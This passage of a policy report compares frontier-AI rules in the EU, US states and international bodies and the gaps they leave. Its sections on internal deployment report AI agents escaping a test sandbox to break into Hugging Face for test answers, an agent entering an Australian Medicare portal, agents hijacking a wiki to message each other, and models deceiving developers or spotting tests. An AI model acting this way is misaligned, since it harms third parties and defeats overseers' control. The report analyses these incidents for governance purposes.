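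No American agency has a right to that notification. The company may ask whether its model is a covered frontier model and, if it is, offer the government up to 30 days of early access.

The company can use the US testing centre's findings in its own risk assessment, so American and European testing can overlap. The Code of Practice requires a Model Report with all the relevant results, which seem to include those from American testers. But the code allows redactions where national security law requires them, and the benchmarks for covered models are classified. The company might therefore learn from the NSA that its model is unusually good at attacking power networks, but be unable to tell the AI Office how the NSA found out.

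On launch day the company sends its Model Report and releases the model without waiting for a reply. If its tests had shown an intolerable risk, both the Seoul commitments and the code would have called for it to stop. Going ahead anyway would have risked only the company's reputation in 2024, but in 2026 the AI Office could treat that as a failure to mitigate systemic risk, for which the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $300 million for this company.

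If the damage from the attack in Spain is serious enough to count as a disruption of critical infrastructure, the code gives the company two days to report it, starting when the company learns that its model was involved. That could be weeks after the attack if Spanish police have to trace the tools first. The White House task force's announcement of October 2026 appears to require a report to the American government too, but the UK institute has no right to one.

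### From voluntary pledge to legal duty

Both the voluntary promises and the laws call for a safety framework. The company promised at Seoul to publish one, and the Code of Practice then made a framework the first of its safety measures. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

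California's legislators acknowledged that this duty grew out of voluntary practice. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but that not all developers reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. New York's legislators copied this finding almost word for word.

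The voluntary practice also gave California another way to regulate AI after a stricter bill failed. The legislature passed that bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to work out another approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law that followed has no "kill switch" requirement and prescribes no particular tests, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains. Developers have to publish how they assess and reduce risks, and a company that had already done this voluntarily for a year could hardly argue that it was impossible.

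The EU code has a similar history. In 2025 Stelling and a partly different group of colleagues compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with what companies already claimed to do. For each measure, they searched safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents from more than a dozen companies for relevant passages. For most measures, they found such passages in documents from at least five companies.

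That finding makes it harder to argue that the code is impractical. It doesn't show that five companies already complied, because a relevant passage can be much weaker than the measure it resembles, and the study did not check whether companies did what they had written. It also doesn't address Meta's objection, which was that the code goes beyond the Act, not beyond what other companies do.

*From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) calls the code the first major effort to turn high-level AI safety principles into "enforceable measures". Prović expects the code's success to depend on political will and enforcement capacity.

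California's law affects the Seoul pledge more directly. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law, whatever the framework contains. If the framework includes the Seoul promise to withhold a model above a certain threshold, releasing such a model becomes a violation. But the law only requires the company to describe how it sets thresholds, reduces risks and reviews them before deployment, not to promise to withhold a model. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a precise, demanding one exposes them to more legal risk.

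SB 53 makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, because the developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Poorly explained changes like those Zhu found could now lead to a fine. But a company could still loosen its framework, release a model and then explain the change within the 30 days.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

None of these state laws covers the model in the example, but further training could easily bring the company under them. The laws count the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as for the original run. If the company used another 6 × 10^25 operations to improve the model, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version would be a frontier model in all three states.

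The table draws on California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
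| **Size of model** | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| **"Large" developer** | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| **Deadline for incident report** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **If people are in imminent danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Independent audit** | No | No | Every year |
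| **Registration with the state** | No | Every two years | Every year |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
| **Federal rules accepted instead** | For incident reports | For incident reports, with a copy to the state | For the whole law, if they also require equivalent audits |

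A developer with less revenue must still publish basic facts about a new frontier model and report incidents. But the fines in the table apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident would not face those fines. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a rich parent company cannot escape the rules by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary.

California's most useful requirement for the improved model is that a large developer must publish, on or before launch day, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A model card is enough if it contains all this. Under the EU's code, the AI Office receives far more detail, but the public isn't guaranteed any test results on launch day. If Google had started selling a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro above the size threshold to Californians in 2026, it would have had to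 publish these summaries by launch instead of listing the safety results as "coming soon".

California's vetoed bill set a 72-hour deadline, which Fisher Phillips called aggressive. California later adopted a 15-day deadline, but New York and Illinois both chose 72 hours, so a company active in all three states will have to meet the shorter deadline from January.

Illinois has the most demanding audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the outcome. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor required by the White House Accord should start work earlier but reports only to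 the company's board.

Companies may struggle to find suitable auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. The same few specialists are in demand as outside evaluators under the EU code.

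The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of the example company's revenue, and the EU's ceiling is 300 times higher. All three laws leave it to the attorney general to sue for these fines. A state case could still harm the company, because the attorney general would have to set out publicly how it broke its own safety policy.

None of the three states accepts compliance with the EU AI Act in place of its own rules. California and New York may accept federal rules, but only on incident reporting. Illinois has a safe harbour that the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls broader, but it is harder to qualify for. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a federal scheme must match the state's requirements on incident reports, catastrophic risk and independent audits. The voluntary June 2026 order on early access includes no such audits.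 The task force's reporting requirement might qualify in California or New York if those states consider it at least as strict as their own.

Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have gone further and let developers meet its requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security rules, or through a suitable agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared companies some duplicate work, but Illinois would have depended on the AI Office to catch violations. SB 315, the law Illinois enacted, has no such clause.

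Companies can reuse much of their paperwork. Latham & Watkins expects a developer that already complies in California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. A framework written for the EU could also serve as the basis for the American ones, since the subjects overlap heavily. But California would require the company to publish what it can give the AI Office confidentially.

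### Different thresholds

The EU presumes that the example model has systemic risk, but the model is too small to be a frontier model in California. Its size is irrelevant under the June 2026 order, and the Seoul commitments cover it only while it keeps up with the best models. A training run of 5 × 10^25 operations was among the largest known in September 2024. If a model of that size has fallen behind by December 2026, the Seoul commitments no longer cover it, but the EU's presumption still applies.

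Europe's lower threshold covers more companies and more models that may turn out to be harmless. The American states' higher thresholds avoid burdening firms behind the frontier but can miss a smaller model that is unusually good at something dangerous. The Commission can designate such a model even if it falls below the EU threshold, while the states would have to change their definitions. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider thresholds used in federal law and international standards.

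SB 53's whistleblower rules already cover smaller models. They protect safety staff who report a catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, which are broadly trained models that others can adapt to many tasks. If the example company has also trained a larger model, the law protects a safety employee who warns California's attorney general about such a risk from the new model, even though the company need not publish a framework for it.

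### Different meanings of an incident

The attack in Spain would not have been reportable in the American states even if the model had been larger. Their definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack also counts only if it happens without meaningful human oversight, and here criminals were directing the model. The next table compares the deadlines for four events involving a model large enough for all the laws to apply.

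| Event | EU Code of Practice | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model to wreck €40 million of power equipment | 2 days | No report |
| Thieves steal the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report |
| The model escapes its developer's control and causes a death | 10 days | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| The model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, and nobody is hurt | No fixed deadline unless it leads to a serious breach or harm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, if it materially raises catastrophic risk |

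The European rules are stricter on theft and on serious but limited damage. The American rules are better for catching warning signs, because they can require a company to report a model that deceives its developer outside a test, even if no one has been harmed. To use one internal procedure in every jurisdiction, a company would have to record all four events and meet the shortest deadline for each.

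California and Illinois also encourage developers to report critical incidents with models below the size threshold. The company could tell California about a death caused by its original model, but nobody could fine it for failing to report it.

### Who has to share what

The AI Office may have the Model Report, the US testing centre may have its own results, and California may have the incident reports for larger models. None of them has a general duty to share these with the others. The Bletchley testing statement also let whoever has the results decide whether to share them.

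The state laws are similarly cautious. California may send incident reports to the federal government but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. New York may pass them to other government bodies, along with summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The public will get anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

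A confidentiality clause in a federal testing contract could also keep a test result out of the company's public report, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

American testers might have seen before the release that the model could disable a power company's controls. After the attack in Spain, the AI Office would receive the report that it had done so. Neither would have to tell the other, and these rules would give the Spanish power company no right to hear from either.

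## What do the rules leave uncovered?

The rules barely cover military AI, and they may not cover models that companies use only internally. A developer can release a model without anyone's approval, and once people have downloaded its weights, nobody can recall it. Most governments also have no right to be told about an incident, even one on their own computers.

The most important gap now is AI companies' internal use of their own models. In June and July 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing models, its agents broke into an Australian government portal and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It is doubtful that any AI law required OpenAI to report either intrusion.

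### Military and national-security uses

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armed forces or private contractors. A company that makes a target-selection system for an air force therefore has none of the duties the Act places on a company that makes CV-sorting software. The Bletchley Declaration doesn't mention military AI, and the companies' testing commitments cover how people might misuse a model, not what armed forces may do with it.

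EU legislators had little room to regulate AI used for national security, because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state. The Act's recitals also describe international law as the better framework for AI used in lethal force. International law applies to weapons that use AI, and it requires many states to review new weapons before using them. But each state does its own review and need not publish it.

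Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems only if they are exclusively military, so the Act can still apply to a navigation system sold to both armies and farmers. The exemption also doesn't cover general-purpose models. If a defence ministry uses a model that is on the EU market, the model's developer must still test it and reduce systemic risks.

The line between national security and policing is harder to defend. The Act limits when police may use live facial recognition in public places, but an intelligence service can use the same cameras and software without those limits. This gives governments that want to avoid the limits a reason to classify an operation as national security. Courts can question that classification, but usually only after the operation.

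### Release without approval

None of the three instruments creates a body that must approve a model before release. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to notify the AI Office "without delay", in the words of the European Commission, but does not have to wait for an answer.

The case for requiring approval before release is that a developer's mistakes can harm the public. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has seen the trial results. An AI developer judges its own test results, and if it judges them wrongly, people may be using a dangerous model before any official has seen those results.

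But an approval body would need a reliable way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Nobody has one yet, partly because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A small office under pressure to decide quickly might approve almost everything, which would give the public false confidence and the developer an excuse if something went wrong.

Governments have other ways to keep a model off the market, such as the EU's interim measures and American export controls, but the AI Office may get the test results too late to act before launch. Requiring approval at release would not have prevented either intrusion in 2026, because OpenAI's agents got out during training and testing.

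### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, because even a recall order from the Commission cannot recover the copies people already have. This matters most when a danger becomes apparent late, as it may if users find new ways to bring out a model's abilities months after its release. At that point, the developer of a closed model could still add safeguards or switch it off.

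The Act also does little about people who remove a model's safeguards. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests usually takes far less computing power than the Commission's threshold for treating the person who modifies a model as a provider. If someone does this privately, only other laws, such as those on computer crime, apply to what they do with the model.

Nobody has to check a developer's assessment before the model's weights are public. This is a larger problem than the Act's exemptions for open-source developers, which do not cover models with systemic risk. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* describes the exemptions as a way to promote transparency and innovation.

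Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its systems two days after detecting it, with help from an open-weight Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites The Wall Street Journal. A security team can run such a model on its own machines without asking the developer for access. One case cannot show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, but a ban on publishing capable models would have deprived Hugging Face of a useful tool.

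Developers can also lose control of weights they keep private, because thieves can copy them. Theft is a crime, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a company to report it. But publishing the weights is legal, and the developer may not know who has them afterwards.

### China

China joined the Bletchley Declaration but not the next day's testing statement or the network of testing institutes. It has therefore made no commitment under these instruments to ensure that outsiders test Chinese models or to share the results.

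China has binding rules, some of which predate the Declaration. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists two sets. Since January 2023, providers of deepfake services have had to remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and report to the authorities. Since August 2023, generative AI providers that detect illegal content or misuse have had to stop it promptly, fix the problem and inform the authorities. China therefore required AI companies to report some incidents two years before the EU did.

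China's August 2023 measures come closer to prior approval than anything in the EU or the United States. A provider must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. But the measures focus heavily on content, including a ban on material that incites people to overthrow the state. A model could satisfy these content rules and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they leave internal use uncovered too.

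European law can partly make up for China's absence from the testing arrangements. The AI Act applies to any general-purpose model that DeepSeek or Alibaba offers in the EU, but the EU would struggle to collect evidence or a fine from a company with no staff or assets in Europe. It could do nothing about a Chinese model that its developer keeps out of Europe.

### Lower-income countries

Lower-income countries have been offered help with using AI but given no right to information about its dangers. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "welcome" policies that could help developing countries build their AI capacity, but promise no money. The New Delhi declaration relies on voluntary schemes. Some lower-income countries, such as Kenya, are represented in the institutions that followed Bletchley.

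These offers do match what governments asked for in their submissions to the UN's 2026 dialogue, which was capacity. People in countries with no AI law may also benefit from the European one, because a developer that adds safeguards for the EU will often sell the same model elsewhere.

That benefit lasts only as long as the developer chooses. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a dangerous model, the order would cover only the EU market, and the company could keep selling the model in Kenya or Bangladesh. Those governments might not learn why the EU had acted. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that Article 78 of the AI Act allows the EU to share information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement, and argues that the United States should use this route. Using it will be harder for a country with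 no AI regulator.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without a public release. Staff might use the model to write code, review security or help train the next model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

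Two months is a short lead, but a company may also run an internal model with fewer safeguards, and more access to the company's own systems, than any version it gives customers. If the model helps design its successor, a fault in it could affect later models. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

Whether the AI Act covers internal deployment is an open question. The main arguments, most of which Pistillo sets out, depend on a few provisions.

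| Provision | Against covering internal use | For covering internal use |
|---|---|---|
| **Articles 2(1) and 3(11)**, on scope | The rules for models apply to providers that place a model on the market | The Act also covers an AI system that a provider puts into service "for own use in the Union", and companies normally build internal models into such systems |
| **Recital 97**, on models | The duties don't apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights | A model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service |
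| **Article 2(6)**, on science | The Act exempts AI developed and put into service only for scientific research | Research meant to improve the company's products is not purely scientific |
| **Article 2(8)**, on development | The Act exempts research and testing before a model is on the market or in service | The exemption ends when staff start using the model for real work |

Another argument for coverage is that Recital 97, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". That sentence comes right after the exception for internal processes, so legislators may have meant to deny the exception to the most capable models.

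If an American developer gives a new coding agent to its engineers in Dublin, then on Pistillo's reading it has put a system into service for its own use in the EU, and the Act applies to both the system and the model inside it. If only engineers in San Francisco use the agent, the Act might still apply when they send its research results to colleagues in Dublin, because the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. A company with no European staff could avoid being covered in either of these ways.

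Pistillo's reading avoids the odd result that the Act would cover a company's weak internal tools but exempt its most powerful models. He also notes that the Commission's guidelines give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. But in ordinary language, a company that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on the market. Pistillo concedes that the widest reading would almost erase the Act's distinction between marketing a system and putting it into service. Several of his best arguments also rely on recitals, which cannot create duties by themselves.

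The argument that the Act covers routine internal use is therefore reasonable but untested. It is much weaker for tests run before anyone in the company uses the model for real work. Pistillo himself thinks Article 2(8) arguably exempts such tests.

California's law is clearer because it explicitly covers catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its frontier models. METR notes that the developer must share its assessments of these risks with the state's Office of Emergency Services. Officials could learn about a type of danger from these assessments, but they would not necessarily hear about a particular incident.

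### The intrusions into Hugging Face and Medicare

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and confined them to an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that was "never intended for public release" (OpenAI, 2026). They took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026).

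Three weeks earlier, another internal OpenAI agent, which was researching medical spending, got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information.

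| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrusion** | 9 to 13 July | 19 June |
| **When the victim learned** | About 11 July, from its own security systems | 11 September, from an email OpenAI had sent the day before |
| **When OpenAI learned** | After Hugging Face had contained the attack, according to Reuters | By 12 August, from a review of past training and test runs |
| **When governments learned** | The FBI knew before OpenAI noticed, according to Reuters; the EU learned from OpenAI's blog post of 21 July, according to Benifei | Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 11 September; the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute about 19 September |
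| **When the public learned** | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 23 September, from the prime minister |
| **AI law that required notice** | Probably none | Probably none |

OpenAI said in its first statement about Hugging Face that its security team discovered the activity internally. Reuters, as relayed by Paganini (2026), reported that OpenAI noticed only after the attack was over. The two accounts are compatible, but OpenAI's statement leaves out the delay. Hugging Face had to announce the breach without knowing who was responsible.

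#### Did any rule require a report on Hugging Face?

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the EU's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on it. This argument is stronger for the research prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had started giving to selected partners in late June. If any of that access put Sol on the EU market before 9 July, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the test came before Sol's release. Even then, someone would have to show that the intrusion was serious enough to report.

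The American state laws also helped little. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and both define a critical safety incident as California's does. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

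KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether models would deceive their developer or attack a real company. But Arnold and Llerena doubt that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it.

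OpenAI disclosed a good deal voluntarily, and a spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. KQED points out that only OpenAI and Anthropic have made such containment failures public. Other developers may have had none, or may not have disclosed them. As long as disclosure is voluntary, companies that admit problems attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

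OpenAI has also filed an EU report on a different incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered the takeover. The Commission confirmed the report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. It is unclear whether OpenAI was required to file, since nobody has shown any measurable harm. EU reports on serious incidents can include data on near misses, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, but a near miss has no reporting deadline of its own.

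#### Would a deadline have helped Australia?

The existing rules covered the Medicare case even less. The agent was internal, the server was in Australia, and OpenAI had found no sign of the kind of harm that must occur before most reporting laws apply. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though its government is considering one for 2027.

OpenAI sent its warning 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after recording it internally. It emailed the warning to an address where the public can report security flaws, and staff saw it a day and a half later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the company constructive and open in its dealings with the government since the breach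 came to light.

If the reporting deadlines in other jurisdictions had run from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had certainly recorded the intrusion, they would have fallen on 15 August in New York (72 hours), 17 August under the EU's code (five days for a serious cybersecurity breach) and 27 August in California (15 days). All three dates are at least two weeks before OpenAI's email. But OpenAI would have sent those reports to officials in New York, Brussels or California, who would have had no duty to tell Australia.

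The deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident, so they could not have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI recorded this one. A company that monitors its agents poorly will discover fewer incidents and therefore report fewer.

Australia was in a better position than most countries. It had backed testing at Bletchley, and its AI safety institute belongs to the international network, but neither led to a warning. Since October the White House task force has apparently required developers to report security incidents involving their models, so the American government should hear about the next case of this kind. Other countries would depend on the developer or the American government to warn them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, expects more such incidents and warned in November that they are often international, according to Uuk.

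### Deliberate gaps, delays and new capabilities

Governments left some of these gaps on purpose. EU legislators exempted military AI and lightened the duties on less capable open-source models. Trump's June order expressly rules out licensing under its section on new models, and the EU's code lets a company release a model without the AI Office's consent. China's distance from the testing arrangements also looks like a choice, by China or by the countries that made them.

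Other gaps exist because some rules do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring begin in December 2027, older general-purpose models have until August 2027 to comply, and the New York and Illinois laws on frontier models take effect in January. These gaps should close then unless the dates are postponed again. But the two new state laws would probably not have required a report on either intrusion, because they copy California's definition of an incident.

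The gap around internal models exists mainly because models have become more capable. Exempting research and testing made sense when a model under test could do little harm outside the laboratory. In 2026 a model could attack a company that had nothing to do with the test. More capable models also make the open-weight problem worse, because publishing one by mistake can do more harm.

The position of lower-income countries doesn't fit any of these explanations well. No government set out to deny them warnings about dangerous models. The EU wrote its rules for its own market. Most testing agreements are between developers and governments that have either leading AI companies or an institute able to test models, and most lower-income countries have neither.

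## Would one international agreement work better than a patchwork?

A single agreement would be better at getting warnings to every country a dangerous model affects, and it could bind rival developers at the same time. But the main AI treaty that governments have signed is not in force, and neither the United States nor China backs the stronger proposals of late 2026. Narrower agreements added to the existing rules could bring many of the same benefits sooner.

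### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the ten signatories that day (Eunews, 2024). Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed later, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). China has not signed.

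The Convention obliges governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must give people a way to challenge AI decisions that seriously affect their rights, and must have a system for assessing and reducing risks. Under Article 16, they must also require testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate". The Convention sets no size threshold for models, no fines and no deadline for reporting incidents. Its parties report their progress to a conference of all the parties.

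These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government chooses between applying the Convention's own obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations on this choice: Norway will apply the obligations to private companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely mainly on the AI Act. The EU's ratification therefore requires little or nothing new from OpenAI or Google in Europe.

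The Convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might bring a case like the Medicare intrusion under the Convention. But the Convention binds only states that have ratified it, and the United States has not.

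By October 2026 only the EU had ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts when the last required ratification is made. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from members. If the last of these came on 15 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

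### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence for governments without telling them what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups, first held in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make rules or inspect a developer.

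According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), the panel still warned bluntly in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the intrusion into Hugging Face. The UN can also reach countries with neither an AI developer nor a testing institute, which most of the other arrangements leave out.

In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to hold governments to that deadline.

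### The proposals of late 2026

| Proposal | What it would do | Support | Opposition or absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call for Control of Frontier AI Models** | Mandatory testing before release, shared incident reports, possibly a new international institution | 21 countries and the European Commission by 22 September | The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by that date |
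| **Technology Stability Board** | Evaluate models before release | Canada; three European civil society groups | No agreement yet in the G7 or G20 |
| **Manchester Compact** | Commit governments to human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use | The UK, which will lead the G20 in 2027 | No agreement yet with the United States or China |
| **EU global pact** | Set common rules through the G7, G20 and UN | The European Commission | President Trump |

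In September, Norway and Finland led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which has signatories as varied as Germany, Kenya, Singapore and Kazakhstan. The signatories ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory" testing, but they don't promise to pass laws that would make it mandatory. They ask UN members only to "explore" a new institution, which would set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when models cross agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the large AI powers that did not sign.

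Canada has the most specific proposal for an institution. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants a board to evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Mark Carney, the prime minister, compares it to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The G20 set up that body after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate national regulators and review whether they apply agreed standards. Its members include the United States and China. It does not inspect banks, and its decisions are not legally binding. A board that tested models would therefore do more than the Financial Stability Board does, but it might still have no power to delay a release.

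On 3 December Solomon said that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). According to Uuk, the groups that wrote to EU leaders in November also support the board.

The British proposal is broader and less defined. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, set out its four principles in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). None contains a threshold or a penalty, so a lot depends on the detailed standards the UK institute is due to publish before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China to join. Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block the compact.

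After Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss global AI rules with the new Congress but expected it to take time. The Democrats won partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

### What a single regime would fix

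Common thresholds would at least settle which models the rules cover, which the EU, the American states and Trump's June order now define differently. The Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process* accepts that fragmented national rules are a real burden for global companies, although that speech is about online platforms and fraud. The burden looks manageable for the largest AI developers, since they can reuse much of their paperwork across Europe and the American states.

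The need to share incident reports is a much stronger reason for an international agreement. Australia had to wait for OpenAI to tell it about the Medicare intrusion, and without an agreement between governments, it cannot require officials in New York or Brussels to pass on the reports they receive.

Five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect the following month. It requires a country to warn any other countries an accident could affect, but lets each country regulate its own reactors. An AI treaty could similarly require countries to warn each other of accidents without settling how governments should license or test models.

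One regime would also reduce the incentive to move to the country with the weakest rules. There is little evidence that leading developers have done this, and moving abroad would not free them from the AI Act as long as they sold their models in Europe. But a company that fears that European law covers internal use can withhold a model from its staff in Europe.

Competition between companies may matter more than competition between countries. Some leading developers now make their pledges to pause depend on what their rivals do. A rule that bound every developer, including those in China, would remove that excuse, but each company would need some confidence that the others were complying.

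### What a patchwork does better

Political scientists call a set of overlapping agreements and bodies, with none in overall charge, a regime complex. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) argues that a regime complex can be easier to adapt than one comprehensive treaty as knowledge and interests change, and can better suit different parts of a problem. It adds that these benefits are not automatic, because overlapping rules can conflict or leave governments in gridlock.

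The short history of AI rules supports the view that a patchwork can adapt faster than a treaty. A treaty finished in 2024 would probably have focused on testing models before release, because governments and companies had discussed that at Bletchley and Seoul. The two intrusions of 2026 happened during training and testing. By then, California had passed a law covering risks from internal use, and the White House Accord later called for controls during training. Amending a treaty with dozens of parties would probably have taken longer.

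Separate rules also let governments try different methods. Illinois chose yearly audits, California chose public risk summaries, and the EU chose inspection by a regulator. But governments will learn from these experiments only if they compare the results, and the Illinois audits don't start until 2028.

The patchwork has a mixed record of withstanding changes in US policy. Trump's revocation of Biden's reporting duty in January 2025 did not affect the AI Act, and European regulators kept their powers when the White House asked companies in September 2026 to keep new models from the UK institute. Britain, however, had only voluntary access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, got that access restored.

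However, European law could not protect European users from the American export controls of June 2026. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed to parliament that users in the Netherlands had abruptly lost access to two Anthropic models because of a purely American decision. Europeans had no say in the decision and could not appeal it. Under a patchwork, one country's rules can stay in force when another country drops its own, but neither country gains control over a model developed in the other.

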